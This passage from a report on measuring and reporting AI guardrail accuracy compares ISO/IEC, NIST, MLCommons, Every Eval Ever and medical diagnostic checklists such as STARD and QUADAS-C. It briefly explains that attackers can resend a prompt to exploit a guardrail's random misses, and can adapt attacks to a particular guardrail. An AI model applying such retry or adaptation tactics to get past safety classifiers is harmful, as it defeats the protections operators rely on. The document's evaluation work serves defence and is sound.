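ISO/IEC's advice on leakage between training and test data is also useful for guardrails. In its example, a classifier learns to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers, using several recordings of each person. If one person's recordings are in both the training and the test data, the classifier can score well by recognising the voice. To prevent this, all of a person's recordings are kept in either the training data or the test data. Guardrail testers can likewise keep all paraphrases of a prompt together.

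ISO/IEC also describes a channel effect, in which how the data was collected gives away the answer. If every cat photo is sharp and every dog photo is blurred, a classifier can sort them by resolution. The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues has a similar weakness, because three of its four datasets supply only unsafe items. A guardrail could catch many of those by recognising their style instead of their harmful content. ISO/IEC suggests balancing the sources within each class.

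The specification also has a clause on statistical tests, including McNemar's test and the Bonferroni correction. One of its notes describes precision-recall curves as preferable to ROC curves for imbalanced data, but researchers still dispute this.

ISO/IEC's draft *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), registered on 29 May 2026, would replace the 2022 edition. It would become a full International Standard and cover more kinds of model. National standards bodies were reviewing the draft in mid-2026, so the 2022 edition was still current then.

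### NIST's draft and the international guidance

NIST, the US standards institute, published the first public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The international network still cited the draft in July, so NIST had probably not finished it by then.

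The NIST AI 800-2 draft concentrates on what language models can do, although NIST notes that many of its practices also suit other properties. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the practices one by one. NIST treats the randomness in a model's outputs and the choice of test items as separate sources of uncertainty. For guardrails, repeat runs address the randomness, and a Wilson interval addresses the choice of items. NIST also suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results alongside the averages, and it lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

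The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeat runs a basic requirement. They tested 14 models and ran each task five times. They argue that two systems can have the same accuracy even if one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails on different tasks in each run.

This distinction matters even more for a guardrail, because an attacker can try again. Suppose a guardrail has a recall of about 90% in a single run. It may always miss the same tenth of harmful prompts, in which case an attacker gains nothing by resending a prompt it caught. Or it may have an independent 10% chance of missing any harmful prompt each time, in which case an attacker who sends one prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

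NIST has also published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark results. It analyses the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks using generalised linear mixed models, which can separate variation between test items from variation between language models. In many cases, this method estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It could also suit guardrail tests, but the three benchmarks cover general knowledge and reasoning, not guardrails.

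The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's draft. It recommends that evaluators always score every model's outputs in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts and settings to find out what each model can do. This supports the rule that each guardrail in a head-to-head comparison runs in its own format against shared labels. The network also treats other people's results on the same benchmark as useful for validation and context, which is how external reference figures should be used.

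### A schema that records who ran the test

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) is a common format for evaluation results, with a community repository to store them. Each record includes who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, the generation settings, how they computed the metrics and, if available, the output for each item. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 more commented informally.

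The field that names who ran the evaluation is the most useful one for borrowed figures. The project accepts results from papers and leaderboards as well as from run logs, so a copied score can be recorded, but the record should name the people who measured it. Had Zaratiana and colleagues used this format, they could not have entered the 54 matching scores as their own without making a false statement.

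However, a schema can't supply what the original source left out. In its report, the Qwen Team doesn't say who tested the competing guardrails, so anyone entering those scores would have to guess or leave the question open. The schema also makes item-level outputs optional. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail registry is narrower but stricter about comparisons, because it blocks rankings across mismatched datasets and thresholds.

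### Verified and unverified results in MLPerf

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf, a set of benchmarks that mainly measure how fast hardware and software can train and run AI models. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who uses an MLPerf benchmark but doesn't submit the result for review to label that result "unverified". MLCommons can insist on this because it owns the MLPerf trademark.

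Guardrail reports could adopt the "verified" label to show whether an outside body has reviewed a result, but it doesn't show whether the figure was borrowed. The "external" label describes who measured it. A careful local test may be unverified, and a copied score may come from a verified run, so a report that uses both labels needs a column for each.

MLCommons is stricter with AILuminate, its safety benchmark for AI systems. The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing any result other than the official ones. This prevents vendors from advertising flattering home-made scores under the AILuminate name, but it also prevents independent testers from publishing a rerun that contradicts an official score. For guardrail research, that harm outweighs the benefit. MLPerf's rule is the better model because it lets people publish unreviewed results with a warning.

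### What diagnostic medicine adds

A diagnostic test classifies patients as positive or negative, and researchers compare its results with a reference standard, such as a biopsy. The resulting table has the same four cells as a guardrail's confusion matrix, though medical researchers usually report sensitivity (recall) and specificity.

STARD 2015 (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is a 30-item checklist for papers on diagnostic accuracy. It calls for the full cross-tabulation of test results against the reference standard, with confidence intervals for the rates. Papers should also state the cut-off for a positive result and whether it was fixed in advance. Another item covers indeterminate results, which are like guardrail outputs with no verdict. The checklist also includes a flow diagram that accounts for every participant. For a guardrail test, this diagram would show how many items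 had no usable verdict.

STARD 2015 is still in use alongside a newer version for AI, STARD-AI. The 2021 protocol for STARD-AI, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, explains that the new version was developed because much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific reporting guidance. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published the final guideline in 2025. It adds or changes 18 items, mainly about the datasets, the algorithm and its evaluation, and fairness between groups of patients.

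Both versions of STARD apply to studies of a single test. QUADAS-C (Yang, Mallett and colleagues, 2021) covers comparisons between tests, but reviewers use it to judge how likely a published comparison is to be biased, not as a reporting checklist. They check, for example, whether every participant had every test or was assigned tests at random, and whether the people reading one test knew the result of the other.

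Medical comparisons often leave out the figures that a paired analysis needs, even though medicine has had a reporting checklist since 2003. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* reviewed 100 comparative studies published between 2015 and 2017. In 90 of them the same patients had both tests, but only 9 of those 90 gave the counts that show how often the tests agreed. The guardrail comparisons by Artificial Analysis and by Oblakov and colleagues also omit these counts.

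### Do comparisons across studies mislead?

Most diagnostic studies evaluate one test, but comparing two tests by using a separate group of studies for each can bias the result, as Leeflang and Reitsma (2018) warn in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*. They recommend including only studies that evaluate both tests in the same patients against the same reference standard. They add that even these studies can mislead, for instance by recruiting unusual patients who would not normally have had both tests.

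*Empirical Evidence of the Importance of Comparative Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Takwoingi, Leeflang and Deeks, 2013) measured how much the choice matters. It found 248 systematic reviews that compared tests, but only 2,113 (31%) of the 6,915 studies in those reviews had compared the tests directly. Thirty-six reviews had enough studies of both kinds to estimate the difference between two tests twice, once from direct comparisons and once from separate studies of each test. This gave 52 pairs of estimates.

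In 10 of the 52 pairs (19%), the separate studies ranked the two tests in the opposite order to the direct comparisons. In 25 pairs (48%), the two estimates of one test's advantage over the other differed by more than a factor of two. The differences were larger than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

Takwoingi and colleagues expressed each test's accuracy as a diagnostic odds ratio. With recall R and false-positive rate F, it is:

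**DOR = [R / (1 − R)] / [F / (1 − F)]**

A guardrail with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 10% has an odds ratio of 81 (9 ÷ 0.111). Halving that ratio while keeping FPR at 10% would lower recall to 82%. A twofold error in the ratio could therefore change which guardrail a buyer chooses.

Comparisons across studies may still be useful, since they agreed with direct comparisons on the order in about four pairs out of five. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, which can easily change the order of two tests with similar accuracy. Direct comparisons are a better guide than separate studies, but not a perfect one, because some of them were biased.

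Guardrail tables that use copied scores are probably less reliable than the medical comparisons in one respect. A copied score usually comes from a single run by one team, while the medical estimates pooled several studies of each test, which averages out some of the differences between studies. Such single-run scores can differ a lot, by 28 points in the case of WildGuard on SafeRLHF.

Guardrail testers also have less excuse for relying on separate studies. Running a second guardrail usually costs little, whereas a second diagnostic test may put the patient through another biopsy or dose of radiation.

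### Where the medical analogy fails

Attackers adapt to a guardrail, whereas tumours don't adapt to a hospital's new scanner. Anti-doping tests are a closer parallel, because athletes can switch to a substance that the laboratory doesn't test for. A confidence interval for recall accounts for chance variation in which attacks of a given kind were sampled, but not for attacks designed later to get past this particular guardrail. Testers should therefore date their attack data and state whether the attackers could try their prompts on the guardrail first.

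The medical checklists also rely on a largely shared definition of the disease. Hospitals may use different tests for tuberculosis but largely agree on what it is, whereas two companies can reasonably disagree about whether a question on drug doses is unsafe, since one may serve nurses and the other schoolchildren. Scoring two guardrails against one set of labels satisfies QUADAS-C, but it favours the guardrail whose policy is closer to the labels. The result holds for the policy used for labelling, and a service with different rules should relabel the items and rescore the stored verdicts.

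Guardrails also change faster than most medical tests. Manufacturers normally have to document changes to a laboratory test, but a provider can change a hosted guardrail without notice. Results for a hosted guardrail may be out of date before publication, whereas a medical accuracy study may remain useful for years.

### Five points, and who has to follow them

The table compares the documents on the five points that matter most for guardrail figures. The minimum record for each rate is more detailed than any of the documents.

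| Document | Counts | Threshold | Uncertainty | Origin of each figure | Same items for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Defines the confusion matrix | No test data for tuning hyperparameters | Significance tests, including McNemar's | No clause on it | Required |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Suggests item-level results | Evaluators document their settings | Covers random outputs and choice of items | No separate practice | Comparability is a design principle |
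| *Every Eval Ever* | Item-level outputs, if available | Settings and metric calculation | Readers can compute it from item-level outputs | Who ran the evaluation | Not required |
| MLCommons' MLPerf messaging rules | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Verified or unverified | Left to the benchmark's own rules |
| STARD 2015 and STARD-AI | Full cross-tabulation | Cut-off, and whether fixed in advance | Confidence intervals | Takes for granted that the authors measured it | Not required |
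| QUADAS-C | Not covered | Whether fixed in advance | Not covered | Takes for granted that the study measured it | Every participant has every test, or chance decides |

STARD comes closest to covering what a guardrail report needs for its own measurements, and ISO/IEC and QUADAS-C have the clearest rules for comparisons. Only *Every Eval Ever* and MLPerf address where a figure came from. No document in the table prohibits ranking copied scores alongside measured ones, although ISO/IEC's requirement for identical test data would exclude most such rankings.

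A company doesn't have to follow any of these documents merely because it publishes a guardrail's recall. ISO/IEC's requirements apply to people who claim to follow the specification or have agreed to it in a contract, and NIST's practices are voluntary. The *Every Eval Ever* format applies to those who contribute to its repository. Anyone who uses MLCommons' trademarks must follow its rules. Authors must follow STARD when a journal requires it for publication, and reviewers choose whether to use QUADAS-C.

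The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to a legal requirement, although companies choose whether to sign it. Its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The chapter is for developers of the most capable general models, so a company that sells only a small guardrail would normally fall outside it.

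For now, the most direct way to make reporting requirements binding is through the purchase contract. A buyer can require the vendor to provide the counts, threshold and item-level verdicts for every rate it quotes.

### Do checklists improve reporting?

Evidence from medicine suggests that reporting checklists have a modest benefit. *Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Korevaar, Wang and colleagues, 2015) examined diagnostic studies in twelve leading journals. Of the 25 items on the original STARD checklist, the average study reported 11.9 in 2000, before the checklist existed, and 15.3 in 2012, still almost ten short of the full list. Reporting may have improved for other reasons, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the checklist.

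McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, conclude from earlier research that guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when authors know about them.

A randomised trial in another field was less encouraging. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) tested the ARRIVE checklist for animal research on 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal requested a completed checklist for about half of them. No paper in either group met every item, and reporting improved on only one item, how the animals were kept.

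The trial tested asking authors to fill in a form, with little checking of whether the paper matched it. Software can use a schema to reject a record with an empty field, so a schema might work better than a form for guardrail figures. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a check for empty fields alone would still accept a wrong threshold or a copied score under the wrong name.
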